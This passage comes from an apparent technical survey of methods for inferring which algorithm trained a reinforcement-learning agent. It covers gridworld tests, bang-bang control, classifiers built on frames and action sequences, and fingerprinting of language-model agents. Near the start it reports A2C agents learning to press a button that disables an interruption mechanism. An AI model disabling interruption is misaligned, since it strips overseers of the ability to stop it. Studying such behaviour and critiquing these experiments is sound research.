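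The original whisky test does not apply to A2C, because A2C does not use epsilon-greedy exploration. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) uses a version that works for agents with or without an exploration rate. After the agent drinks the whisky, the environment replaces its chosen action with a random one 90% of the time.

Another of the gridworlds does separate A2C from Rainbow. A mechanism may interrupt the agent on its way to the goal, and the agent can disable it by pressing a button. A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow ignored the interruptions, as theory had predicted. A2C's updates depend on the rewards that followed its actions, so an interruption counts against the route where it happened. Rainbow's Q-learning update estimates an action's value as though the agent could choose freely from the next step on, so the estimate doesn't account for the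 interruption.

An observer could see an agent go to the button without access to its network. But the button should separate on-policy from off-policy learning, not policy-gradient from value-based methods, so a SARSA agent would have a reason to press it too. The test also requires an environment that interferes with the agent's actions, which an observer may not be able to arrange.

### Extreme actions in continuous control

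When actions are continuous, such as steering angles, the observer can also look at how large they are. Many trained controllers mostly use the ends of the range, turning the wheel fully left and then fully right with little in between, which engineers call bang-bang control. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, traced this behaviour to the tasks researchers train such agents on.

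Their argument comes from optimal control theory. Take a system whose state changes at the rate $f(s) + g(s)a$, with an action $a$ between −1 and 1, and a reward of $r(s)$ minus a cost $c(a)$ for acting. At each moment, the best action maximises

$$\lambda a - c(a)$$

where $\lambda$ measures how much a push in the positive direction improves the rewards still to come. If acting costs nothing, this expression is a straight line in $a$, so its highest point is at one end of the range. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the best action is 1, and it would still be 1 with $\lambda = 0.01$. If the cost is $|a|$, the best action at $\lambda = 0.6$ is 0, because any push costs more than it gains. If the cost is $a^2$, the best action is 0.3. The learning algorithm appears nowhere in this calculation.

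Seyde and colleagues tested PPO, SAC, MPO and DreamerV2. MPO is an off-policy method that improves a policy using learned Q-values, and DreamerV2 learns a model of its environment from images. They replaced each agent's usual bell curve over actions with a choice between the two extreme values, and compared both versions on simulated robotics tasks. The restricted agents generally did as well as the originals under all four algorithms. Exceptions included SAC on tasks with a pole on a cart and DreamerV2 on a task where a robot finger spins an object.

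They also found that unrestricted MPO agents mostly chose actions near the extremes on the finger task and with a two-legged and a four-legged robot, even though the whole range was available. On a pole task that penalises large actions, the agent swung the pole up with extreme actions, then held it steady with actions near zero. Adding penalties for large or abrupt actions to the four-legged robot's reward made its movements smaller and smoother, though the algorithm stayed the same.

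Bang-bang behaviour is therefore common to agents trained with quite different algorithms, which makes it a poor way to tell the algorithms apart. It is better evidence about the reward, which probably penalised large actions little or not at all. It isn't evidence for DQN either, even though DQN needs a list of separate actions, because a controller with a continuous range can produce the same movements. The algorithms may still differ in how often their agents take extreme actions. Seyde and colleagues show the distribution of actions only for MPO, and the success of restricted PPO and SAC agents doesn't establish how often unrestricted ones choose the extremes.

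The reward can change behaviour just as visibly when the actions are discrete. Beylier and colleagues trained A2C agents on two versions of Pong with a second ball. One version rewarded agents for hitting only the original ball, and the other rewarded them for hitting both balls. They then gave 20 agents from each version 100 trials in which the agents could reach only one of the balls. Agents rewarded for only the original ball mostly went for that one, and agents rewarded for both mostly went for the added one. An observer who didn't know the rewards could easily mistake this for a difference between algorithms.

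### One DQN agent and one PPO agent in Pong

In *Use Bag-of-Patterns Approach to Explore Learned Behaviors of Reinforcement Learning*, Alicioglu and Sun (2024) compared the play of a DQN agent and a PPO agent, each trained for 25 million steps. They encoded each time step of a game as a five-letter word representing the ball's position, the paddle's position, the action and the reward, then counted how often each word occurred. They also traced the ball's movements over the steps before common words to find recurring routes.

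The DQN agent won its two reported games 21–8 and 21–10. Its most common word appeared 68 times in one game and represented a ball in the bottom right, a paddle in the lower middle and the "fire" command, which doesn't move the paddle. The agent had found a position from which its returns kept sending the ball along the same route, so it could mostly stay still. It scored 18 of its 21 points by that route in one game and 20 of 21 in the other. The PPO agent lost 10–21 and 12–21. It moved up and down frequently, and the ball took a wider variety of routes. Alicioglu and Sun call the DQN agent's behaviour "repeated" and the PPO agent's "hesitated", and attribute the difference partly to the randomness of PPO.

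With one agent of each kind, however, the comparison can't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the random starting weights. Suppose half of trained Pong agents learn to hold still, whatever their algorithm. In a quarter of such comparisons, the DQN agent would then hold still and the PPO agent would move about, purely by chance. A second game with the same two agents doesn't help, because it shows only that each agent behaves consistently.

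The two agents also differed in skill. An agent that has found a winning position needs to move very little, while one that keeps misjudging the ball has to chase it. The difference in movement may therefore reflect skill rather than the algorithm. PPO's losses are unlikely to be typical of actor-critic methods, since Wu and colleagues' A2C agents came close to the maximum score in Pong.

The settings are another possible cause. Alicioglu and Sun used Mnih and colleagues' settings for the DQN agent, but changed the PPO agent's learning rate, entropy bonus and convolutional layers. They suggest that the altered network may have missed what the agent needed to see, and that PPO may have needed longer training. The learning rate alone can make a large difference. In the Breakout experiments of *A Comparative Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2024), A2C learned almost nothing at low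 learning rates and did much better at higher ones, while DQN worked across a wide range.

Alicioglu and Sun do not report whether the PPO agent sampled its actions from its policy or always took the most probable one. If it sampled them, some of the movement up and down could come from the sampling, and the same network might have moved less often if it had always taken the most probable action.

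A fair comparison needs several agents per algorithm, with the same network, similar scores and the same way of choosing actions. Beylier and colleagues' Atari experiments met much of this standard, with ten agents per algorithm. If each agent had a 50% chance of holding still, regardless of algorithm, the probability that all ten DQN agents would do so and none of the ten PPO agents would is about one in a million.

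## Classifiers that name the algorithm from observations

Alicioglu and Sun chose by hand what to count in a game of Pong. An observer with enough labelled examples can instead train a classifier, a program that learns which features separate one group of examples from another. Such and colleagues built a classifier that identifies an agent's algorithm from still pictures of the game, which show the situations the agent reaches, and Chen and colleagues built one that uses the agent's actions. Both classifiers are closed-set, meaning they can only choose among the algorithms in their training data.

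### Single frames of the game

Such and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of 13 Atari games, using agents from their collection. They recorded 2,501 frames from each agent over several runs. With three agents for each of seven algorithms, this gave about 52,500 frames per game, of which they held out 20% for testing. The classifier had two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers, and they stopped training early to limit overfitting.

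The classifier received only the newest of the agent's four frames, so it had no information about movement or about what the agent did next. A single frame shows where things are, along with anything else on the screen, such as the score. The classifier therefore depends on how often each algorithm's agents reach a given situation. Let $d_k(s)$ be the share of algorithm $k$'s frames that show situation $s$. If every algorithm supplies the same number of frames, the probability that a frame showing $s$ came from algorithm $k$ is

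$$P(k|s) = \frac{d_k(s)}{\sum_j d_j(s)}$$

Suppose there are only two algorithms, each supplying the same number of frames, and the submarine in Seaquest is near the surface in 30% of the frames from the first and 10% of the frames from the second. A frame with the submarine near the surface then has a 0.75 probability of coming from the first algorithm. If agents trained by the first algorithm reach each situation as often as agents trained by the second, no classifier of single frames can tell them apart, even if they learned in very different ways.

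Such and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine two kinds of accuracy. Precision is the share of frames labelled "A2C" that really came from A2C agents, and recall is the share of A2C frames that the classifier labelled "A2C". The F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.5 give an F1 score of about 0.62. Random guessing among seven equally common algorithms would score about 0.14.

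Averaged over the algorithms, the score was 0.96 in five games (Amidar, Asterix, Asteroids, Venture and Zaxxon) and lowest in Atlantis (0.73), Assault (0.86) and Seaquest (0.88). The mean over all 13 games was about 0.91, and no algorithm scored below 0.5 in any game. A single still picture therefore contains a good deal of information about which set of agents produced it.

In Seaquest, the classifier most often confused A2C, evolution strategies and the genetic algorithm with one another. A2C learns by gradients and the two evolutionary methods do not, so this confusion has little to do with how the algorithms work. Such and colleagues attribute it to all three settling on the same poor strategy. The pattern of confusion was similar when they combined the results from all 13 games. They also compared the agents by projecting the console's memory, whose 1,024 bits hold the complete state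 of the game, onto a plane where similar states lay close together. Agents trained with A2C and evolution strategies covered much the same area, and Ape-X agents covered a different one.

Differences in skill between agents may also help the classifier. In Venture, DQN and A2C often failed to learn, and the average F1 score was among the highest. An agent that has learned nothing may spend the game in places that a better agent soon leaves, and a classifier can tell the two apart from that difference alone.

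### Sequences of actions

The method of Chen and colleagues relies on shadow agents, which the observer trains with known algorithms to obtain labelled examples of behaviour. It works as follows:

1. Choose the candidate algorithms, a minimum reward and a sequence length. Chen and colleagues used DQN, PPO, A2C, ACER and ACKTR.
2. Train shadow agents with each algorithm on the target agent's task, starting the environment from different random seeds.
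3. Test the shadow agents and discard any that do not exceed the minimum reward. Chen and colleagues kept 50 per algorithm for each game.
4. Run each remaining agent from different starting conditions, record 50 sequences of up to 200 actions, and label them with the agent's algorithm. Five algorithms, 50 agents and 50 sequences make 12,500 sequences per game.
5. Train a classifier on a random 80% of the sequences and test it on the other 20%.
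6. Run the target agent on the same task, record a sequence of its actions, and take the algorithm to which the classifier gives the highest probability.
7. Repeat the previous step from other starting conditions and choose the most frequent answer.

The minimum reward in step 3 prevents the classifier from succeeding merely by separating agents that learned the task from agents that did not. Agents above the minimum may still differ in skill.

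Step 4 also records the states, but the classifier receives only the actions, so a log of the target agent's commands is enough to classify it. The observer still needs a working copy of the task to train the shadow agents, and training 250 of them for each game takes considerable computation. Chen and colleagues point out that the observer does this training once and can then classify any number of targets. Those targets must be on the same task, because a classifier trained on Pong commands is of no use for a different set of actions.

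Without the states, the classifier cannot check whether the agent chose different actions in the same state, as the repeated-state test does. It has to find patterns in the order and frequency of the actions. In CartPole, the agent can only push the cart left or right. One agent might balance the pole by alternating single pushes, and another by making two pushes left and then two right. Both push left half the time, so the classifier could only distinguish them by the order of their pushes.

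To use that order, Chen and colleagues chose a long short-term memory network, or LSTM. It is a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory forward. At each step, an LSTM updates its memory $c_t$ by

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$$

where $\tilde{c}_t$ is new content, computed from the current action and the network's previous output, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. The gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ hold values between 0 and 1 that determine how much old memory to keep and how much new content to add. If an entry of $f_t$ stays at 0.99, about 37% of the corresponding memory survives 100 steps. At 0.9, almost nothing does. The network learns how to set its gates, so it can keep traces of early actions when they help to identify the algorithm.

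After the last action, a fully connected layer and a softmax turn the LSTM's output into five probabilities, one per algorithm. Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct algorithm. The loss is 0.22 when that probability is 0.8 and 1.61 when it is 0.2, as it would be for a uniform guess.

### Accuracy in CartPole and Pong

In CartPole, the LSTM labelled 82.4% of the test sequences correctly on average, compared with 20% for random guessing. An ordinary feed-forward network reached 60%. A support vector machine, which looks for the widest boundary between groups of examples, reached 46.3%, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 44.6%.

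The LSTM's advantage was greatest for DQN. It recognised 95% of DQN sequences, while the feed-forward network recognised 47%, the random forest 37.6% and the support vector machine 21%. PPO was much easier to recognise, and even the weaker methods identified between 77% and 80% of its sequences. Chen and colleagues say the support vector machine and the random forest did poorly because they are unsuited to sequences. A feed-forward network has a related difficulty. It treats each position in the sequence as a separate input, so it has to learn a short pattern again for every position where it might occur, whereas an LSTM applies the same rule at every step.

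| True algorithm | Correct in CartPole | Most common wrong label | Correct in Pong | Most common wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 99% | ACKTR (0.6%) | 86% | DQN (14%) |
| DQN | 95% | PPO (5%) | 100% | None |
| A2C | 82% | ACER (16%) | 68% | ACKTR (31%) |
| ACKTR | 82% | ACER (13%) | 93% | PPO (4%) |
| ACER | 54% | A2C (28%) | 99% | PPO (1%) |
| Mean | 82.4% | | 89.2% | |

Most of the errors in CartPole were among A2C, ACER and ACKTR, which makes sense because ACER and ACKTR are closely related to A2C. In Pong, the classifier again confused A2C with ACKTR but hardly ever mislabelled ACER. Similarity in design is therefore only a rough guide to how hard it will be to tell two algorithms' agents apart.

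Chen and colleagues attribute the high accuracy for DQN to the fact that it was the only value-based method of the five. But the LSTM recognised PPO even more reliably in CartPole, and ACER almost as reliably in Pong, so an algorithm can be easy to recognise without belonging to a different family. The LSTM may also have benefited from a difference in how the agents chose actions. According to Chen and colleagues, their DQN agents always took the best action, while their PPO and A2C agents sampled from their policies. A classifier that detects this randomness would do well on these agents but fail on a PPO agent whose developer had switched sampling off.

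The figures for individual algorithms give little support to their further suggestion that Pong is easier than CartPole because it has six actions instead of two, so each action carries more information about the agent. ACER alone rose by 45 percentage points. Without it, the mean for the other four algorithms is about 90% in CartPole and 87% in Pong, so the larger set of actions did not generally make identification easier. The two games also differ in many other ways, so a fair test would vary the number of actions within one game.

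Precision is more useful than recall to an observer who has only the classifier's answer. The LSTM recognised every DQN sequence in Pong, but it also labelled 14% of PPO sequences "DQN". In a test set with equal numbers of sequences from each algorithm, a "DQN" label is therefore correct about 88% of the time. If the observer expects PPO agents to be five times as common as DQN agents, and ignores the other three algorithms, the figure falls to 59%.

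Longer sequences gave higher accuracy. Chen and colleagues tried sequences of 50, 100 and 200 actions and used 200 for the other experiments. In CartPole, 200 actions cover a whole episode. A Pong episode can last up to 10,000 actions, so 200 may be as little as 2% of it. They did not use whole Pong episodes because doing so would take more resources and risk overfitting. Adding a second LSTM layer made little difference.

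### Agents trained with other settings

All the shadow agents used the default settings of OpenAI Baselines, a public collection of reinforcement learning programs, but a real target's developer may have chosen different settings. Chen and colleagues therefore trained new CartPole agents with a higher or lower learning rate, twice as many training steps or an extra hidden layer, and used the same classifier to predict each agent's algorithm.

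| Change to the target agents | PPO | DQN | A2C | ACKTR | ACER | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 95% | 82% | 82% | 54% | 82.4% |
| Learning rate 50% higher | 98% | 80% | 73% | 86% | 58% | 79% |
| Learning rate 20% lower | 91% | 72% | 86% | 91% | 52% | 78.4% |
| Twice the training steps | 83% | 88% | 71% | 87% | 71% | 80% |
| One more hidden layer | 65% | 96% | 72% | 66% | 59% | 71.6% |

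Chen and colleagues take these results as evidence that the classifier learned characteristics of the algorithms rather than just memorising samples. The means are far above chance, and these targets were new agents. In the main test, the random split could put sequences from the same agent in both the training and test sets.

Accuracy changed more for some individual algorithms than it did on average. Lowering the learning rate by only 20% reduced accuracy for DQN from 95% to 72%, and adding a layer reduced it for PPO from 99% to 65%. Longer training raised it for ACER from 54% to 71%. Chen and colleagues do not give the number of new agents behind each figure, so some of these changes could come from a few unusual agents. Even so, an observer who does not know the target's settings cannot assume that the accuracy measured for its algorithm with default settings applies.

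The test with an extra layer helps to rule out one explanation for the classifier's high accuracy on DQN. By default, the DQN agents in CartPole had one hidden layer and the others had two, so the classifier might have detected the smaller network instead of the algorithm. But it still recognised 96% of the DQN agents' sequences when those agents had two hidden layers, like the other agents in the training data.

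Chen and colleagues changed one setting at a time and kept the changes fairly modest, because larger ones can make training unstable. They did not vary the entropy bonus or test agents that always take the most probable action, though both affect how random the behaviour looks. They also treated an agent with a new learning rate as having the same algorithm, whereas Beylier and colleagues would treat the algorithm as different.

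### Which actions influenced the classifier

Chen and colleagues used LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) to find out what the LSTM relied on. LIME repeatedly alters parts of one example and records how the classifier's output changes. If replacing an early "up" in a sequence lowers the probability of A2C from 0.70 to 0.55, while replacing a later "down" lowers it by only 0.01, then the early "up" contributed much more to the label.

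They applied LIME to 200 randomly chosen Pong sequences from the training data and picked the action that contributed most in each. For A2C, this was usually an "up" near the start, and for ACKTR a "down" near the start. For DQN, the influential actions were mostly early idle steps. For PPO and ACER, they occurred throughout the sequence. PPO's were "down" actions whose contributions varied widely, while ACER's were "up" and idle actions with contributions of similar size.

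The result for DQN is similar to the behaviour of the agent that Alicioglu and Sun observed, which mostly held its paddle still. The results for A2C and ACKTR are harder to explain, because neither algorithm's update rule refers to a direction on the screen. If the early movement depended only on an agent's random starting weights, some A2C agents would tend to move up and others down. A preference for "up" across A2C agents would need another cause, perhaps in the software or in the way a game begins. The classifier might also have learned the habits of particular agents, and the LIME results would look the same. Chen and colleagues drew the sequences from the training data, so the analysis cannot distinguish between these explanations.

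LIME also measures how much an action influences the classifier's prediction, not how often agents take it. An early "up" can be strong evidence for A2C even if A2C agents move down just as often over the whole sequence. Chen and colleagues describe the results as behavioural preferences of the algorithms, but they would have to count the actions to establish such preferences.

### Voting over several episodes

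The accuracy figures are for single sequences, but an observer can usually record more than one. In the method's final step, the observer classifies several sequences and takes the most frequent label. Chen and colleagues propose this to reduce the effect of chance, but they don't report the accuracy of the vote.

ACER in CartPole shows what the vote could achieve at best. The classifier recognises 54% of its sequences. If 11 sequences were independent, the probability that more than half of them get the right label would be

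$$\sum_{k=6}^{11}\binom{11}{k}\,0.54^k\,0.46^{11-k} \approx 0.61$$

ACER doesn't need more than half the votes to win, because the wrong labels are divided between A2C and ACKTR. It could win with five votes if neither of the others gets more than four. Including such cases raises the probability that ACER wins to about 0.75, and with 51 independent sequences it would be about 0.98.

Sequences from one agent are not independent, however, because the same network produces all of them. If an ACER agent has learned a style typical of A2C, it will probably show that style in every episode. In the extreme case, the classifier would always recognise 54% of ACER agents and never recognise the other 46%. Its accuracy would then be 54% both on single sequences and after a vote, however many episodes the observer recorded.

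The truth is probably somewhere in between. A standard formula for correlated samples gives a sense of how much each extra sequence is worth. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the results for two sequences from the same agent, $n$ sequences give roughly as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. At $\rho = 0.5$, 11 sequences are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of sequences is worth more than two. The value of $\rho$ for these agents is unknown, since it depends on how the errors were spread over the 50 agents of each algorithm. Starting the game from different positions helps, particularly with a deterministic agent, which would otherwise repeat much the same sequence. But it does not change the network being observed.

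Voting cannot help either if the target's algorithm is not among the candidates. The softmax divides a total probability of 1 among the five algorithms, so the classifier would also give a TRPO agent one of their names, possibly with high confidence. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier fails on algorithms outside its pool, such as an ensemble of several models. The observer can add an algorithm by training shadow agents with it, but this only covers algorithms the observer thinks to include.

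### Later and related work

A few preprint and web searches on 4 December 2026 found no replication of either experiment and no newer classifier that identifies a trained agent's algorithm from its behaviour. The 2025 survey by Wu, Wang and colleagues describes research on extracting deep reinforcement learning models as limited, and its account of algorithm identification still consists of a description of the LSTM by Chen and colleagues.

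Some methods for copying agents do not identify the learning algorithm first. *Model Extraction Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning Based Controllers* (2023), for example, assumes that the attacker has side information about the optimisation problem behind the controller. The attacker uses this information to prepare a set of candidate controllers, then narrows them down by comparing their outputs with observed state-action pairs. *FLARE* (2023) studies A2C, DQN and PPO agents in Pong and Ms. Pacman, but it provides an ownership fingerprint and does not identify algorithms.

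*Know Your Enemy*, by Caulfield Curley, Mason and Mannion, also supports using sequences, though for a different task. The task was to detect whether an agent's opponent had learned to behave adversarially, using only what the agent under attack could observe. Common classifiers given a single time step were correct at most about 71% of the time. With a series of time steps, accuracy rose to about 98%.

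The most closely related work is a master's thesis on agents that are still learning, *Opponent Identification in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Spinelli, 2020). It presents a method for identifying an opponent's update rule from a finite set of gradient-based algorithms. Each candidate rule implies a different next strategy, so the observer can compare these predictions with what the opponent does next. Spinelli tested the method in a small grid environment and in Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails and one of them wins if the coins match.

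Spinelli also developed an active version, in which the observer chooses its moves to make the candidates' predictions differ as much as possible. The difference is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which determines how quickly observations favour one prediction over another. Suppose one rule predicts heads with probability 0.50 and another with probability 0.52. If the first is correct, the divergence is about 0.0008 per move. If the observer can make the predictions 0.50 and 0.80 instead, the divergence is about 0.22, so each move provides nearly 280 times as much evidence on average. The observer must see the strategy change, so the method cannot be used on an agent that has finished training.

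## What the accuracy figures do and do not show

Chen and colleagues' LSTM identified the right algorithm for most sequences in both CartPole and Pong, so agents from the five training programs must have behaved differently. That doesn't establish that the learning algorithm caused the difference. A classifier will use anything that distinguishes the groups it is trained on, and the five groups of agents may have differed in more than their learning algorithm.

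### The same agents in training and testing

Chen and colleagues divided the sequences at random between the training and test sets without keeping each agent's 50 sequences together. The test set held 20% of the sequences, so the classifier was trained on about 40 sequences from each agent it was tested on.

The classifier could therefore learn to recognise 250 individual agents and memorise each one's label, without learning any feature that the 50 PPO agents share. It would then do well in the test but no better than chance on new agents, which are the only ones an observer needs to identify.

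The test with changed settings, which used new agents, rules out pure memorisation as the explanation for the CartPole results, because memorisation alone would have given about 20% accuracy and the mean stayed above 70%. Some of the drop from the main test may come from the new settings and some from the unfamiliar agents, and only a test of new agents with default settings could separate the two. Pong had no test with new agents, so there is no evidence that the accuracy there extends to them. Pong agents also have more room to develop individual habits, because their networks take in far more than the four numbers that describe a CartPole state.

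The test was also smaller than the number of sequences suggests, because the roughly 500 test sequences for each algorithm came from only 50 agents. An accuracy of 82% would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points if the 500 sequences were independent, but closer to 11 points if all the sequences from one agent tended to get the same label. The frame classifier of Such and colleagues relied on only three agents per algorithm, 21 in all, so its scores may largely reflect how those particular agents behaved.

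### One library, unequal skill and one game at a time

All the shadow agents came from OpenAI Baselines, and the changed-settings test left most of that library's code unchanged. Such code can strongly affect results. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a catalogue of 37 implementation details needed to reproduce PPO's results on Atari games. It also cites a study of 250,000 agents in which three choices accounted for most of the variance: rescaling the observations, starting from orthogonal weights and lowering the learning rate during training. None of these is specific to one algorithm. If a library applies one of them to PPO but not to A2C, a classifier can learn to detect that choice instead of the algorithm.

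According to the same survey, the most consequential detail is how a program handles time limits. A CartPole episode can end because the pole falls or because time runs out. No reward can follow a fall, but a pole that is still up when time runs out could have earned more. With a reward of 1 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, the total discounted reward for a pole that never falls is 100. A program that treats the time limit as a fall gives the last step a value of only 1. If a library's DQN and PPO programs handled the limit differently, their agents could learn different behaviour for a reason unrelated to either algorithm.

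Differences in the agents' skill could also explain the accuracy. Chen and colleagues required agents to reach a minimum reward but did not match their scores above it, and they report no scores for the agents in the changed-settings test. Doubling the training steps made PPO agents harder to recognise and ACER agents easier. One would expect these shifts if the classifier relied partly on how far an agent's training had progressed, but they could also result from testing a small number of new agents.

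Each classifier also covers only one game, and the changed-settings test does not address this. The main results suggest that the traits that distinguish an algorithm's agents may depend on the task. ACER was the hardest algorithm to recognise in CartPole but one of the easiest in Pong. If its agents shared a distinctive trait regardless of the task, they should have been easier to recognise in CartPole too.

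The choice of algorithms also limits the conclusions. The pool held one value-based method (DQN), four actor-critic methods and no pure policy-gradient method such as REINFORCE. With only one value-based method, any peculiarity of the DQN implementation, such as its agents always taking the action with the highest estimated value, could be mistaken for a trait of the whole family. A better test would add agents trained with QR-DQN, another value-based method, to the targets but not to the training data, and check whether the classifier labels them "DQN".

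### Where one algorithm ends and another begins

The labels A2C and PPO overlap. Huang, Kanervisto and colleagues (2022) compared the two algorithms line by line in *A2C is a special case of PPO* and found that a developer can turn PPO into A2C by changing its settings.

| Setting | A2C | PPO, as usually run |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | RMSprop | Adam |
| Steps between updates, per copy of the game | 5 | 128 for Atari, 2,048 for simulated robots |
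| Advantage estimate | Return minus state value | Weighted mix of short and long returns |
| Use of each batch | One update on the whole batch | Several passes in smaller batches |
| Rescaled advantages | No | Yes |
| Policy objective | Log-probability times advantage | Clipped probability ratio times advantage |
| Critic's loss | Squared error | Clipped squared error |

The policy objectives look like the deepest difference, but it disappears when PPO makes only one update per batch. The new policy and the old one are then still the same, so the ratio $\rho_t$ is 1 and clipping has no effect. The gradients also match:

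$$\nabla_\theta\, \rho_t \hat{A}_t = \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t|s_t)}\hat{A}_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\,\hat{A}_t$$

The second step holds because $\pi_\theta = \pi_{\text{old}}$, and the result is A2C's update. Huang and colleagues confirmed this by running both algorithms on CartPole for 3,000 steps with the same random seed and matching settings. They report that the trained networks were identical. As a check, they printed the sum of the weights in each layer, and these sums agreed to four decimal places.

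An observer who calls such an agent "A2C" is therefore neither clearly right nor clearly wrong if its developer ran a program called "PPO". Many possible agents fall between the two, such as one that makes two updates per batch or takes 20 steps between updates. The LSTM hardly ever confused PPO with A2C in CartPole, but it only had to distinguish two sets of default settings. Huang and colleagues make the same point about earlier research that compares the two algorithms.

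The boundary between PPO and TRPO is uncertain for a different reason. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that additions that appear only in the code, or that papers mention as minor details, account for most of PPO's advantage in reward over TRPO and fundamentally change how the methods work. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, they also found that PPO did just as well without clipping, and that TRPO matched PPO once it had the same additions. But in the original PPO experiments, agents without clipping or a penalty did worse than random. Both results could be right if the other additions also keep the policy from changing too fast.

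Agents with equal scores may still behave differently. But if the additions shape an agent more than the clipping does, a classifier trained on standard programs may learn to recognise the additions, and may mistake a TRPO agent that has them for a PPO agent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes from studies of this kind that the implementation is part of the algorithm. On that view, an observer who answers "PPO" would also have to name the program and its settings.

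Even the division between value-based and policy-gradient methods has exceptions. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (2017) concerns agents that receive an entropy bonus with weight $\beta$. A soft Q-learning agent does not always pick the action with the highest Q-value. It draws action $a$ with a probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$, which means that

$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + \beta \log \pi(a|s)$$

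where $V(s)$ is a state value that includes the expected bonus. A network that outputs Q-values therefore also defines a policy and a state value. Let $y$ be the training target, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Reducing half the squared error between $Q$ and $y$ changes the weights in the direction

$$\big(y - \beta \log \pi - V\big)\big(\nabla V + \beta \nabla \log \pi\big)$$

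The first bracket is the reward and entropy bonus the agent obtained, minus the amount it predicted. The term that multiplies this difference by $\nabla V$ corrects the state value, as a critic's training does, and the term that multiplies it by $\beta \nabla \log \pi$ makes actions that did better than predicted more likely, as an actor's training does. So the Q-learning update is an actor-critic update when averaged over actions from the current policy.

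The equivalence between policy gradients and soft Q-learning does not make DQN and PPO the same. DQN learns from old data and uses the highest next Q-value, while the equivalence needs an entropy bonus and data from the current policy. *A short variational proof of equivalence between policy gradients and soft Q* (2017) treats ordinary Q-learning as the limit in which $\beta$ goes to zero. But *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* reports that the equivalence holds on Atari games under practically relevant conditions. A classifier that separates DQN from actor-critic agents may therefore be detecting the replay buffer, the exploration or the way the agent picks its actions, rather than a difference between learning values and learning a policy.

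### When two algorithms reach the same policy

Identification also has a limit that no classifier can overcome. The probability that a finished agent produces a particular recording of states and actions is

$$P(\text{recording}) = p(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t|s_t)\,p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)$$

where $p$ describes how the environment starts and changes. The learning algorithm affects this probability only through the policy. If two algorithms reach the same policy, every recording is equally likely under both, and the observer learns nothing about which one trained the agent.

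A game with two states shows this. The ball is either above or below the paddle, and the agent moves up or down. Moving towards the ball gives a reward of 1 and moving away gives 0. The next ball is then equally likely to appear above or below the paddle, and the discount factor is 0.5. The best policy has a value of $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 2$ in either state, so the right move has a Q-value of $1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 2$ and the wrong one has a Q-value of $0 + 0.5 \times 2 = 1$.

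| Fully trained agent | Outputs for the two moves | How it chooses | Probability of the right move |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Q-values of 2 and 1 | Highest | 1 |
| PPO, run deterministically | Scores of, say, 5 and 0 | Highest | 1 |
| Soft Q-learning, $\beta = 1$ | Q-values 1 apart | Softmax | 0.73 |
| Actor-critic, entropy bonus of 1 | Scores 1 apart | Softmax | 0.73 |

The DQN and PPO agents have different internal values but always make the same moves. The soft Q-learning and actor-critic agents have the same action probabilities in both states, so more observations will not distinguish them. The repeated-state test can't separate the two agents in either pair.

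Real tasks usually have many good policies, and identification can work to the extent that different algorithms tend towards different ones. If the game were changed so that both moves earned 1 when the ball is below the paddle, for example, 90% of DQN agents and 60% of PPO agents might learn to always move down in that state, and the rest to always move up. A longer recording wouldn't help, because each agent repeats the same move. Even the best classifier could only answer "DQN" for agents that move down and "PPO" for those that move up. With equal numbers of both, this is right for 90% of the DQN agents and 40% of the PPO agents, or 65% overall.

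Watching the agent while it learns would provide more information, because algorithms can reach the same policy through different intermediate policies. In the original two-state game, a policy-gradient agent might start by making the right move with probability 0.50. With exact gradients and a step size of 1, three updates raise this to 0.62, 0.73 and 0.80. A DQN agent that explores on 10% of steps makes the right move with probability 0.05 or 0.95, depending on which Q-value is higher, so its behaviour changes in a single jump. Spinelli's method for identifying a learning opponent relies on this kind of evidence.

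The timing of policy changes could help too. With its usual settings for simulated robots, PPO keeps the same policy for 2,048 steps and then changes it, whereas A2C updates every five steps. Five steps are too few to measure a policy by watching, so the observer would need to query the agent between updates. A developer can also set PPO's interval to five. With all the settings that Huang and colleagues matched, PPO and A2C make the same updates throughout training, so watching them learn would not tell them apart either.

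### Stricter tests on language-model agents

Research from 2026 on a related problem shows how much accuracy can depend on test conditions. It covers agents in which a large language model chooses actions such as clicks or file edits. A program called a harness, or scaffold, gives the model its instructions and carries out its actions. The aim is to identify the model or the product, and the results do not show which algorithm trained it.

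In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolls, keystrokes and timing of 14 models as each did two question-answering tasks on Wikipedia and two shopping tasks on Amazon. A classifier then identified the models from these recordings. Its macro F1, the average F1 score over all models, was between 0.73 and 0.79 when all the candidate models were known in advance, about ten times chance. The researchers then changed the conditions between training and testing.

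| Training data | Test data | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One task, 14 models | Same task | 0.73–0.79 |
| One task, 14 models | Other task on the same website | 0.41–0.56 |
| Both tasks on one website, 14 models | Either of those tasks | 0.71–0.81 |
| Both tasks on one website, 14 models | The other website | 0.26–0.30 |
| One harness, six models | Same harness | 0.80–0.83 |
| One harness, six models | A different harness | 0.10–0.21 |
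| Both harnesses, six models | Either harness | 0.74–0.81 |

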